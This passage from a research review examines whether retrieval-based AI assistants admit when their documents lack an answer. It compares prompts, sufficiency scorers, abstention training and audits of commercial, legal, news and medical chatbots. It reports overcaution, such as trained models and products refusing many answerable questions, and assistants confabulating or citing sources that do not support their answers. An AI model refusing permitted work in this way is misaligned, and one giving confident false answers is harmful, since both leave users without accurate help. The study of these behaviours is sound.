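Some kinds of ambiguity are also harder for models to identify. When models correctly labeled a question ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did and to unclear scope much less often. For example, a parent might ask how much painkiller a child can have, and the scope is unclear because the question could mean per dose or per day. A model might overlook this and give a daily total that the parent mistakes for a single dose.

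Su and Cardie did not test whether a model with the leaflet recognises that the child's dose is absent but answers anyway. The explanation for ambiguous questions may not apply here, because detecting that a question has too many answers could be easier or harder for a model than detecting that the text contains none.

Ren and colleagues' earlier results are closer to the case of a missing answer. With search results, GPT-4 rarely said in advance that it could not answer, but it rejected many more of its answers when asked to check them afterwards. Checking an existing answer may be easier for the model than predicting whether it can produce one. A separate request to check the answer may therefore reveal at least some uncertainty that the original response left out.

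## Instructions, sufficiency checks and training that change disclosure

Given the same documents, a model can disclose many more or many fewer gaps in its knowledge, depending on its instructions and training. Researchers can test this by keeping the documents fixed, changing either the instructions or the training, and checking whether disclosure changes.

### Changing the instructions

The cleanest test of an instruction is DeclineCraft's small one-passage test, mentioned earlier. Its stricter prompt, which Thakur and colleagues took from RefusalBench, confines a model to the passage. With that prompt, the nine configurations declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. With DeclineCraft's own prompt, which also lets a model use its own knowledge, eight models in another one-passage run admitted an average of 58.5% of the gaps. The two runs used different models and judges, so the size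 of the difference is only approximate.

As reported earlier, the stricter prompt also raised refusals of answerable questions to 33–78%. Only 46% of those questions came with their source passage, so many of the refusals were correct under the material-only rule. But even if none of the other passages contained the answer, the configuration that refused 78 of every 100 questions must have refused at least 24 of the 46 that came with the right passage, so the restriction was too strong for that model. The configuration that refused 33 must have answered at least 21 of the other 54 from memory, by guessing or from a passage that happened to contain the answer, so the restriction may have been too weak for that model.

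An instruction can also nearly eliminate disclosure. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek's chat model on 500 questions from HotpotQA, including 204 for which the search had missed some of the supporting evidence. With an ordinary prompt, the model signalled the lack of evidence on 76.0% of those 204. With SuRe, a method which has the model summarize the passages in support of candidate answers, it did so on 1.0%. The passages were the same, and both prompts included an example of a refusal. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to SuRe's assumption that the passages always contain an answer. On the other 296 questions, SuRe raised correct answers from 68.9% to 84.1%, so a developer who tested only answerable questions would have preferred it.

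Xie and colleagues tried three milder changes with six models that could search. They also tried adding documents that say a question has no answer (last row of the table).

| Change | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Prompt says that abstaining is a valid response | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Prompt gives examples of abstention | 63.4% | 69.6% |
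| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Added documents | 53.8% | 70.9% |

The prompt changes raised abstention by 10–13 points, while search lowered it by only about 2.5 points in most models in the same study. A small difference in wording between the two arms could therefore create or hide an effect as large as the one attributed to search.

The documents varied in this experiment because the models could choose whether to search. For GPT-4o-mini, the examples of abstention cut the researchers' measure of computation per correct response by two thirds, probably because the model searched less. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fewer misleading documents.

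Accuracy fell by less than two points on average, and some models showed no measurable loss. When Llama 3.3 70B first judged whether each question was answerable, its abstention rate rose from 48.5% to 63.9% and its accuracy went from 71.3% to 71.9%. But when the prompt only said that abstaining was valid, its accuracy fell to 65.8%. Qwen3-235B had the best result with that statement, which raised its abstention rate from 52.5% to 68.8% without lowering its accuracy. A developer would have to test each prompt on the model they plan to use.

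Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. They make up half of this test, probably far more than in ordinary use. Suppose the examples of abstention turn 13.2% of responses to unanswerable questions from wrong answers into abstentions, and 1.8% of responses to answerable questions from correct answers into abstentions. If a share *u* of all questions is unanswerable and a wrong answer costs *k* points, the score per 100 questions changes by

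13.2*ku* − 1.8(1 − *u*)

With a penalty of *k* = 1, the examples help only if more than 12% of questions are unanswerable, but that threshold falls to about 3% with *k* = 4, the penalty used in the commercial audit.

Earlier turns in a conversation can act like an instruction. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the same final questions in conversations of one to nine turns. Its abstention rate fell when the earlier questions were answerable, and stayed level or rose slightly when they were not. A parent who has already asked about the adult dose, storage and side effects, all covered in the leaflet, may be less likely to learn that the child's dose is missing.

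A model that is allowed to decline may still answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 small and medium-sized open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0–99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient text and refused 0.3–29.7% of 300 with sufficient text. Some answers given with insufficient text may have been correct from memory, so the answer rates measure failures to follow the instruction, not confabulations.

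The models differed in how well they told sufficient text from insufficient text, as well as in how readily they refused. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B answered almost the same share of the questions with insufficient text (40.0% and 40.7%), but Phi-4 wrongly refused 18.3% of those with sufficient text and Qwen3-14B wrongly refused 27.0%.

### Adding documents that say the answer is unknown

Changing the documents while keeping the prompt the same can also increase disclosure. For the last row of the table, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the searchable collection.

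Abstention rose in all six models, but only by 2.7–4.2 points. The researchers suggest that, besides the poor retrieval mentioned earlier, the many ordinary documents may have outweighed the artificial ones. If the search rarely found the artificial documents, we can learn little from this result about how a model responds when it receives one. The result does show that adding documents to a large collection does little unless the search also finds them.

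The remedy may work better for a short text that the model receives whole. The publisher of the painkiller leaflet could add the line "This leaflet does not give a dose for children under 12." The model would then only have to repeat that line instead of noticing that the dose is missing. None of these studies tested such a line, and a publisher can add one only for gaps it has thought of.

### Checking the text before answering

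A developer can also leave the model's instructions unchanged and have separate software decide whether the user sees its answer. Joren and colleagues base this decision on both a rater's label of whether the text is sufficient and the model's confidence in its own answer. They reject the simplest rule, declining whenever the rater judges the text insufficient, because models correctly answered 35–62% of such questions. Their method has four steps.

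1. A rating model called FLAMe labels the text sufficient or insufficient. It can read only a limited amount at once, so the researchers split the text into pieces of about 1,600 tokens and call the whole text sufficient if any one piece is. This could miss an answer that depends on facts in two different pieces.
2. The answering model rates its own answer. For open models, the researchers sample 20 answers to each question and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. For commercial models, where this would cost too much, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.
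3. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, learns from past questions how well the label and the confidence rating predict a wrong answer.
4. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system abstains whenever the predicted reliability of an answer is below it.

Written in terms of the probability *p* that an answer is right, with confidence *c* and a label *s* that is 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise, the regression has the form

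*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bc* + *ds*))

The values of *a*, *b* and *d* come from the data. Suppose they are −2, 4 and 1.5, and the developer requires *p* to be at least 0.7. At 60% confidence, *p* is 0.87 if the text is sufficient and 0.60 if it is not, so the system answers only if the text is sufficient. At 90% confidence, *p* is 0.83 even if the text is insufficient, so the system answers. Sufficient text lowers the confidence needed for an answer from about 71% to 34%.

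Joren and colleagues judge the method by the share of the system's answers that are correct, comparing systems when they answer the same share of questions. Adding the sufficiency label improved the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The baseline system already abstains when its confidence is low, so this figure measures only the label's added benefit.

Gemma 27B gained the most, over 10%, on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of questions. If that means five percentage points, about 17 more of the 350 answers given to 500 questions were correct. On Musique, Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly. The regression gave the label a weight of zero there, and there was no gain.

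The method works with commercial models whose weights the developer cannot change, and the developer can set a higher threshold for medical questions than for casual ones. But it controls only whether the system abstains. If the system declines because confidence was low, "the leaflet does not contain this" could be false. To disclose the right reason, the developer would also have to use the sufficiency label to choose the explanation the parent sees.

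The uncertainty estimate in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, described earlier, is a related approach. Chen and colleagues want a check that takes little enough compute to run on every question before the model writes anything. Their scorer, RINSE, uses only the question and the passages. It combines three ratings: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages, taken together, as sufficient. RINSE adjusts each rating for the number of passages, puts all three on a common scale and adds them.

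RINSE, which scores whether a text is sufficient to answer a question, was tested on pairs of texts, one sufficient and one not. For example, one question asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The sufficient text has a passage that names the director and another that gives his year of birth. The insufficient text replaces the passage giving the year with one about an award. Averaged over six datasets, RINSE gave the sufficient text the higher score in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method, 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked to judge sufficiency, and 50% expected by chance. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

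The researchers also checked whether a scorer could succeed on such pairs without judging sufficiency. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. The count did little better than chance, at 57.3%, when the unanswerable questions were near misses that people had written about the same passage.

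Some of RINSE's lead may come from similar cues. On one of the six datasets, the number of passages alone predicted the right label in 89.1% of pairs. When the researchers kept only pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 77.3% and the commercial model 77.4%. On two other datasets, RINSE still led by seven to ten points after they controlled for a different cue.

Ranking the two members of a pair is also easier than an assistant's task. A parent asks one question about one leaflet, so the system needs a fixed cut-off that works across different questions. A scorer could order every pair correctly and still score the insufficient version of an easy question above the sufficient version of a hard one.

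### Training a model to decline

Training can change how a model responds to missing information, with no need for a separate check. Joren and colleagues tried a simple version, fine-tuning open models on questions after replacing some of the correct answers with "I don't know". The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In one case, Mistral abstained more but answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the approach needs more work.

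Trust-Align uses preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses to the same prompt. The better response is an answer supported by the documents, or an abstention if they do not support one. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule grades the model's responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It aims to train a model to say "I don't know" and name the information it lacks, which would be more useful to a parent than a bare refusal.

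Thakur and colleagues tested both independently on DeclineCraft with five retrieved passages. Trust-Align raised the share of gaps that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model admitted from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The next table shows the share of questions each model declined. For the two untrained models, the figures on answerable questions are inferred from their published accuracy. The last column subtracts the rate for answerable questions from the rate for unanswerable ones, as a crude measure of how well a model distinguishes the two.

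| Model | Gaps admitted | Answerable questions declined | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 33 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 52 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 53 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 32 |

By this measure, Trust-Align made the 3B model far more willing to refuse but no better at telling the questions apart, and it made the 7B model worse at this. The 3B model's refusals also suggest that it did not improve. Before training, it scored 43.2% on the questions it later refused, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. If the refusals had mainly removed questions the model would get wrong, the first score would have been much lower.

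Trust-Align learned to answer only from the supplied material, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory, so some of Trust-Align's refusals were correct under the rule it had learned. But the search had supplied the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so this difference can explain only a small part of a refusal rate above 56%.

Abstain-R1 did better, although most of its improvement came from its prompt. Its admissions of gaps rose by 52 points, but the prompt alone accounts for 40 of those, since the untrained model admitted 75.7% of gaps with the same prompt. Training added the other 12 points, while refusals of answerable questions rose by less than three points. This is a good tradeoff, especially since Abstain-R1 trained without any documents. However, its overall accuracy was 44.9%, below the untrained model's 49.1% with the usual prompt.

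Thakur and colleagues conclude that training to abstain moves models along a trade-off instead of beyond it, meaning that no trained model clearly beats the best of the other 40 configurations at a similar attempt rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, admitted as many gaps as Abstain-R1 and attempted more answerable questions. This is a demanding standard for a 3B model. The untrained Qwen2.5 models began well below the best configurations and Abstain-R1 came close to them, which may be real progress for a model of its size.

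### Can training improve both rates?

Zhao and colleagues designed GRACE to improve answers and disclosure together. To build the training data, they ran several search methods on each question. They made sure half of the results included the supporting passages, and in the other half they replaced those passages with ones that lacked the evidence. The replacements ranged from loosely to closely related, which makes it harder for the model to succeed by checking only the passages' subject, as T5 did in the experiment by Abdumalikov and colleagues.

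The model learns to begin each response in one of two ways. It either quotes the evidence it is using or states that the evidence is insufficient and that it is relying on its own knowledge. Then it gives an answer. The scoring rule works in stages:

- A response in the wrong format scores 0.
- A response in the right format that makes the wrong choice scores 0.5.
- A response that correctly reports missing evidence scores 1.5.
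- A response that correctly relies on the text scores 1.5, plus a bonus for how closely its quotation and answer match the key.

Suppose the model produces four responses about the child's dose. Two report that the leaflet does not give it, one treats the adult dose as evidence, and one has the wrong format. Their scores are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.875. Training subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 0.96, 0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. It then makes the responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

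The score does not depend on whether the answer after a disclosure is right. "The leaflet has no dose for children, but from general knowledge it is 200 mg" would score 1.5, the same as a response with the correct 100 mg, and the test counts both as successes. GRACE therefore trains and measures gap disclosure instead of abstention, so its results are not directly comparable with Trust-Align's on DeclineCraft.

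Chen and colleagues object to trained abstention because they think it rewards a model for answering what it already knows, regardless of the passages. They include GRACE among the methods they criticize, but this objection fits GRACE poorly because its score depends on whether the evidence was present. Their stronger objection is that a developer has to repeat the training for every new model and may be unable to apply it to a commercial one.

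Zhao and colleagues tested two models on HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They claim a good balance between correct answers and disclosures. The table shows the rates before and after training, with another language model as the judge.

| Model and dataset | Correct when evidence was present | Gap disclosed when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
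| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

Training raised both the correct-answer rate and the disclosure rate only for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, which gave about 6 more correct answers out of 296 and 11 more disclosures out of 204. The researchers ran the training once, so gains this small could be due to chance. Llama's result on QASPER is better evidence that a model can disclose more without losing many correct answers, since its disclosure rate rose by 44 points while its correct-answer rate fell by half a point. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama had refused most questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and training made it answer far more often but disclose only half as many gaps.

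The average of the two rates rose in all four cases, by 4 to 22 points. This suggests that training improved the models' judgment as well as changing how readily they refused.

The same paper shows how much depends on what the training rewards. All versions of Qwen3-4B in the next table received the same retrieved passages, but each used its own prompt. ARENA is a reinforcement-learning method whose reward, according to Zhao and colleagues, does not account for missing evidence. The imitation row is for a model trained to copy correct responses from GRACE's training data.

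| Training | QASPER: correct | QASPER: disclosed | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Imitation | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

ARENA reduced disclosure by more than 20 points on both datasets, which supports the earlier suggestion that training a model to always answer teaches it to treat any text as a reason to answer. Trust-Align refused too much, as it did on DeclineCraft. GRACE beat imitation on both rates in both datasets. Both methods used the same data, so GRACE's scoring rule probably contributed to the result.

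GRACE had an advantage over Trust-Align and ARENA because it trained on examples from the same two datasets as the test. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. GRACE's training requires people to mark the key evidence for each question, which limits the subjects developers can use it for.

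## Commercial assistants with documents or web search

Commercial assistants combine the model, the search software and many of the instructions in one product. The customer may supply the documents, but the vendor decides most of what happens when the search finds no answer. Tests of these products measure what users receive, but they isolate the effect of reference material less well, because competing products differ in much more than their documents.

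### An audit of three document-search products

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. The OpenAI product used GPT-5.4, the Google product used Gemini 3 Flash, and the CustomGPT.ai product used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave all three the same web documents and turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting. They also tested GPT-5.4 unaided. They asked each system every question three times.

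The documents covered all but 18 of the questions, the canaries described earlier, which a grounded system should decline.

| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| Unaided GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Exempt |

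The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Google's answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, compared with 12 for OpenAI's and 9 for CustomGPT.ai's. Google's product also had the highest overall accuracy, and nearly half of its two-point lead over OpenAI's came from canaries that it answered correctly from memory.

The published counts also show how well each product distinguished covered questions from uncovered ones, the canaries. OpenAI's product declined 78% of the canaries and about 2% of the covered questions. CustomGPT.ai's declined slightly more of the canaries (83%), but it also declined about 10% of the covered questions, which it should have answered. Google's product declined almost nothing. The paper reports two refusals out of 3,000 in one place and four in another.

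The three products gave 74 answers to the canaries, and 29 of these (39%) were wrong, compared with about 2% of their answers to covered questions. Users could not have identified the wrong answers by checking whether a source was attached. Google's product reported supporting text on nearly every request, and 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to covered questions cited a source.

The documents in this audit answered nearly all the questions, so these errors hardly affected the totals. If the documents lacked the answer to a fifth of all questions and the products behaved as they did in the audit, Google's product would give a wrong answer to about 9% of all questions and OpenAI's to about 4%. Do Rosario and colleagues expect worse results with private documents, such as contracts or medical records, because a model will not have learned their contents in training. If the products answered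 uncovered questions just as often but were always wrong, the error rates would be about 22% for Google and 6% for OpenAI. The researchers did not test private documents, and a model might decline questions about an unfamiliar contract more often than questions about a public fact.

The researchers attribute the canary results to each product's policy for weak search results. CustomGPT.ai's product declined covered questions 289 times, and 258 of those responses had no citations. The researchers infer that the product declined because its search returned nothing. This is plausible, but a refusal has nothing to cite, so it could lack citations even if the search had found something. Either way, the collection contained the answer, so a user told that the documents lacked it would have been misled, as with the Qwen models that Fischer and colleagues tested on biology papers.

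### How much the audit's flaws matter

Despite its weaknesses, the audit shows that documents and permission to decline are not enough to make a product admit when the documents don't contain an answer. OpenAI's and Google's products had the same documents and the same instruction, which told them to rely on the documents and gave them wording for declining. One answered 4 of the 18 questions the documents didn't cover, and the other answered practically all of them. If the two were equally likely to answer, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

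The cause of the difference is less clear, since the two products use different models and different search software. The Google result also applies only to the configuration tested. The researchers wanted to use a larger Gemini model, but Google limited their account to 250 requests a day. They also wrote a stricter prompt but did not use it. In DeclineCraft, a stricter prompt greatly increased refusals.

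Of the other two products, CustomGPT.ai's answered three of the 18 canaries and OpenAI's answered four, which is too small a difference to rank them on so few questions. The canaries may also be more obscure than the other 982 questions, or the web pages covering them may be worse.

CustomGPT.ai, whose product has the lowest canary rate, employs do Rosario and colleagues. They disclose this and have published every request, response and judge's vote, so that others can recalculate the results. Their product came last of the three on their main score, which subtracts four points for each wrong answer. A usage limit delayed some of the judges' votes, and when the researchers added them, 12 of about 3,000 grades changed. Ten of those changes favoured their product, but that is too few to matter.

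The decision to count true answers from memory as violations matters more, because it changes which product ranks first. Under that rule, with a penalty of nine points, CustomGPT.ai's product overtakes Google's, 0.65 to 0.59. If true answers to canaries counted as correct, Google's would stay ahead, about 0.70 to 0.67. The rule suits customers who want every answer to come from approved documents, but not those who only want true answers.

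Even that second customer might prefer Google's product to decline more often. It got 33 canary trials right and 20 wrong, so answering them was better than declining only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.7 times the benefit of a correct one.

CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer most often, even though it never received the instruction to decline because its platform does not accept instructions with each request. Leaving out the instruction should have made the product answer more often, so adding it would probably not reverse the result. But the platform has a standing instruction for each project, and other parts of its design may also encourage caution. The rate of declining therefore describes the product as sold and is weak evidence of how Claude Sonnet 4.6 would behave elsewhere.

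The exempt baseline is the main limit on what the audit can show about whether documents increase disclosure. The audit came close to a direct comparison, because OpenAI's product and the unaided system ran the same model. That model declined 16.0% of all questions unaided and 3.3% with documents, but the documents had supplied nearly all the missing answers. The product declined 78% of the questions the documents did not cover.

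Unaided GPT-5.4 failed to answer 71.4% of all questions correctly and declined 16.0%, so it declined at most 22% of the questions it could not get right. This 22% is not comparable with the 78%, because the two figures cover different questions under different rules. The paper does not give a separate result for the unaided model on the 18 canaries, but readers could calculate it from the published responses.

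Retrieval clearly reduced errors. GPT-5.4 alone answered about 55% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 2% for OpenAI's product. This is close to a best case because the researchers built the document collection around the questions. A company's own documents will rarely match its users' questions so well.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers had commercial products of this kind earlier, and vendors advertised them as a solution to invented court cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4, which was given no documents (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024).

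The researchers graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An "incomplete" response declined to answer, missed the point of the question, or was correct but lacked citations. The table's last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two in its row.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
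|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but two did so partly because they answered fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI made relatively few false statements overall because it answered so little. Excluding incomplete responses, more than 40% of the answers from each Thomson Reuters product contained a hallucination, and Magesh and colleagues found that these answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

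Ask Practical Law AI's high rate of incomplete responses probably reflects its narrow collection. It searches only articles written by the company's lawyers, while the other two products search court decisions and statutes. Joren and colleagues hope that systems with retrieval will decline more often when their documents cover less. But the 62% also includes irrelevant and uncited answers, so the product must have told the lawyer about a gap in a smaller share of responses, and the published categories do not show how much smaller.

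The comparison with GPT-4 is unfair, particularly on how readily each system admits what it does not know. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that it would make definite claims they could check, but they gave the commercial products only the question. If GPT-4 declined to answer less often, the reason could be this instruction rather than the products' documents.

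The legal study shows how a product can answer when its search has failed. When asked for the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case written by another judge. The researchers think the search matched the name to this short court order because it mentioned a judge nine times and had a plaintiff called William Luther. The citation led to a real document, so it was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that LexisNexis intended. The order was a near miss, like the Magma Cube page in DeclineCraft, but the product treated it as an answer instead of replying that it had found no such judge.

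Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 20% of Westlaw's. In many of these cases, the honest response would have been to report that the search had not found the relevant law. Westlaw's hallucinations came mainly from faulty reasoning, which occurred in 61% of them. The product often drew wrong conclusions from documents that seemed relevant, and sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided. Better disclosure of gaps would not have prevented these errors. The researchers could see which documents each product had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so the percentages are informed estimates.

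All of these figures are out of date. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests, and GPT-4 Turbo, the model used for comparison, is several generations old.

### News answers and web search

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, studied AI assistants that millions of people use to follow the news (*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of responses, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

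heise's *European Broadcasting Union*, a news report on the study, puts the assistants' refusal rate at only 0.5%. The EBU's announcement does not give the figure, so it is second-hand. heise takes it as proof that the assistants would rather give a poor answer than none.

That goes too far, because a low refusal rate is only a problem where the assistant could not find the answer. The journalists based their test on 30 questions about current events, most of which were presumably answerable from published news. For example, in May 2025 three of the assistants still named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. The correct information was widely available online, so the assistants should have found it rather than declined to answer. Still, a fifth of the responses contained major inaccuracies, about 40 times the number of refusals. In some of those cases, the assistant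 should surely have admitted uncertainty.

The EBU study has no group of assistants without web search, but NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, provides a comparison over time. Each month it gives leading assistants prompts about false claims in the news and records whether they repeat the claim, correct it or do not answer. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the spread of live web search, which gave the assistants material to answer with but also exposed them to propaganda sites.

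NewsGuard (2025) counts both false claims and non-responses as failures. By that definition, the assistants' "average fail rate" fell from 49% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, although NewsGuard's press release announces that it doubled. The assistants corrected the false claim in 51% of responses in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Users received more corrections but also more false claims, because the assistants had stopped declining to answer.

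The exchange looks very different one month earlier. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers 11 assistants instead of 10 but uses the same three outcomes.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Corrected the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

By July 2025, non-responses had already fallen by 26 points, and corrections had replaced nearly all of them. Most of the rise in false claims came in the following month, which is too short a time for the gradual spread of web search to be a convincing cause. The results also vary widely from month to month. False claims and non-responses together fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The fall in non-responses is large enough to stand out from this variation, but the doubling of false claims may depend heavily on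 which months NewsGuard chose to compare.

Companies also changed more than web search during the year. They replaced their models (ChatGPT was running GPT-5 by the August 2025 audit) and may have relaxed their rules about discussing politics. Either change could reduce non-responses even without web search. NewsGuard did not test the same assistants with search turned off, which would have helped to separate the causes.

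Not every non-response is an admission of ignorance. NewsGuard describes two kinds that have disappeared, and the 31% figure combines them. In one, the assistant mentioned that its training data ended before the event, which discloses a gap in its knowledge. In the other, it refused to discuss a sensitive topic, which doesn't show what it knows. The prompts also concern false claims, so the best response is a correction, as with the question about tiger eggs. This makes NewsGuard's audit closer to the false-premise questions of Xie and colleagues, on which search modestly reduced abstention, than to DeclineCraft's questions about missing facts.

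The results for individual companies fit poorly with web search being the main cause of the increase in false claims. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity had the largest increase, from zero to 46%. But Perplexity was already a web search product in 2024, so adding search cannot explain its increase. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years, and the company had told a French newspaper that the false claims came from versions of its assistant both with and without web search.

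## Medical questions outside the guideline, and the cost of each error

A hospital or health service can restrict a chatbot to documents that doctors have checked. This keeps a lot of bad advice out of its answers, but patients also ask about things the documents don't cover. The chatbot then has to admit that it doesn't have the answer, which leaves the patient to decide what to do next.

### A cancer chatbot with a trusted source

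Japan's National Cancer Center runs the Cancer Information Service, a website of medically reviewed information for the public. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, used its pages to build two chatbots, one with GPT-4 and one with GPT-3.5. They built two more that relied on Google search results and two with no reference material. All six received the same 62 questions in Japanese. The researchers based 31 questions on the service's pages and the other 31 on posts from Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site. They confirmed that the service did not cover the second set.

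The table shows the number of questions, out of 31 in each half. The researchers counted invented names, wrong information and unsupported medical claims as confabulations.

| Chatbot | Covered: answered | Covered: confabulated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service pages, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service pages, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google results, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
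| Google results, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Unaided GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| Unaided GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

Both service-based chatbots declined every question the guideline didn't cover, while the unaided models answered all of them and confabulated on about a third. These results are uncertain because each chatbot tried each question only once. A chatbot with a 10% chance of answering each uncovered question would still have about a 4% chance of declining 31 in a row.

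For example, one question asked which hospital in a part of Sapporo would be best for a friend with bile duct cancer. The service-based GPT-4 replied that its text had no information about hospitals there. The GPT-3.5 version added that a cancer support centre could help find one, which is more useful to the friend. The unaided models listed hospitals, including one that does not exist.

According to the paper, every question came with the same instruction, which included the words "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know". The unaided models never said this, but since all the models were allowed to, permission probably does not explain the difference. However, the instruction also told the models to use "the following pieces of context", which the unaided models did not have, so it may have been easier for the grounded models to follow.

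The Google-based chatbots confabulated less than the unaided ones overall. On the uncovered questions, they did so only because the Google-based GPT-4 answered fewer of them. When it did answer one, it confabulated 38% of the time (6 of 16), compared with 35% for unaided GPT-4 (11 of 31). The Google-based GPT-3.5 declined nine uncovered questions but still confabulated on one more than the unaided version did.

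These questions were not necessarily gaps for the Google-based chatbots, because the web may have had answers that the service lacked, though those answers may have been wrong. When asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, both chatbots named turkey tail, a claim the researchers class as lacking evidence. If a web page made this claim, the models read the page correctly and the error was in the source. A model that is good at detecting missing information would make the same mistake.

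The service-based GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that its source covered, while GPT-3.5 declined only one. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search or the page indexing may have failed. But both chatbots used the same collection and search method, so a failed search should have affected both. GPT-4 may have been stricter about what counted as an answer, or GPT-3.5 may have supplied missing information from memory.

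The test was probably easier than real use. The covered questions came from the service's pages, so the search was likely to find the right page. Some of the uncovered questions, such as those about local hospitals and mushrooms, were unrelated to anything on the website. Questions that the website partly covered would have been harder to decline, such as one about a treatment missing from the page on the relevant cancer.

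One researcher classified all the responses and consulted an experienced physician about unclear cases. Many responses mentioned "the provided text", so he could often have told which ones came from a grounded chatbot. The models are also old, since the researchers ran them between May and September 2024. Newer models may decline to answer more often without reference material, as GPT-5.4 did in the commercial audit.

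### Newer clinical comparisons

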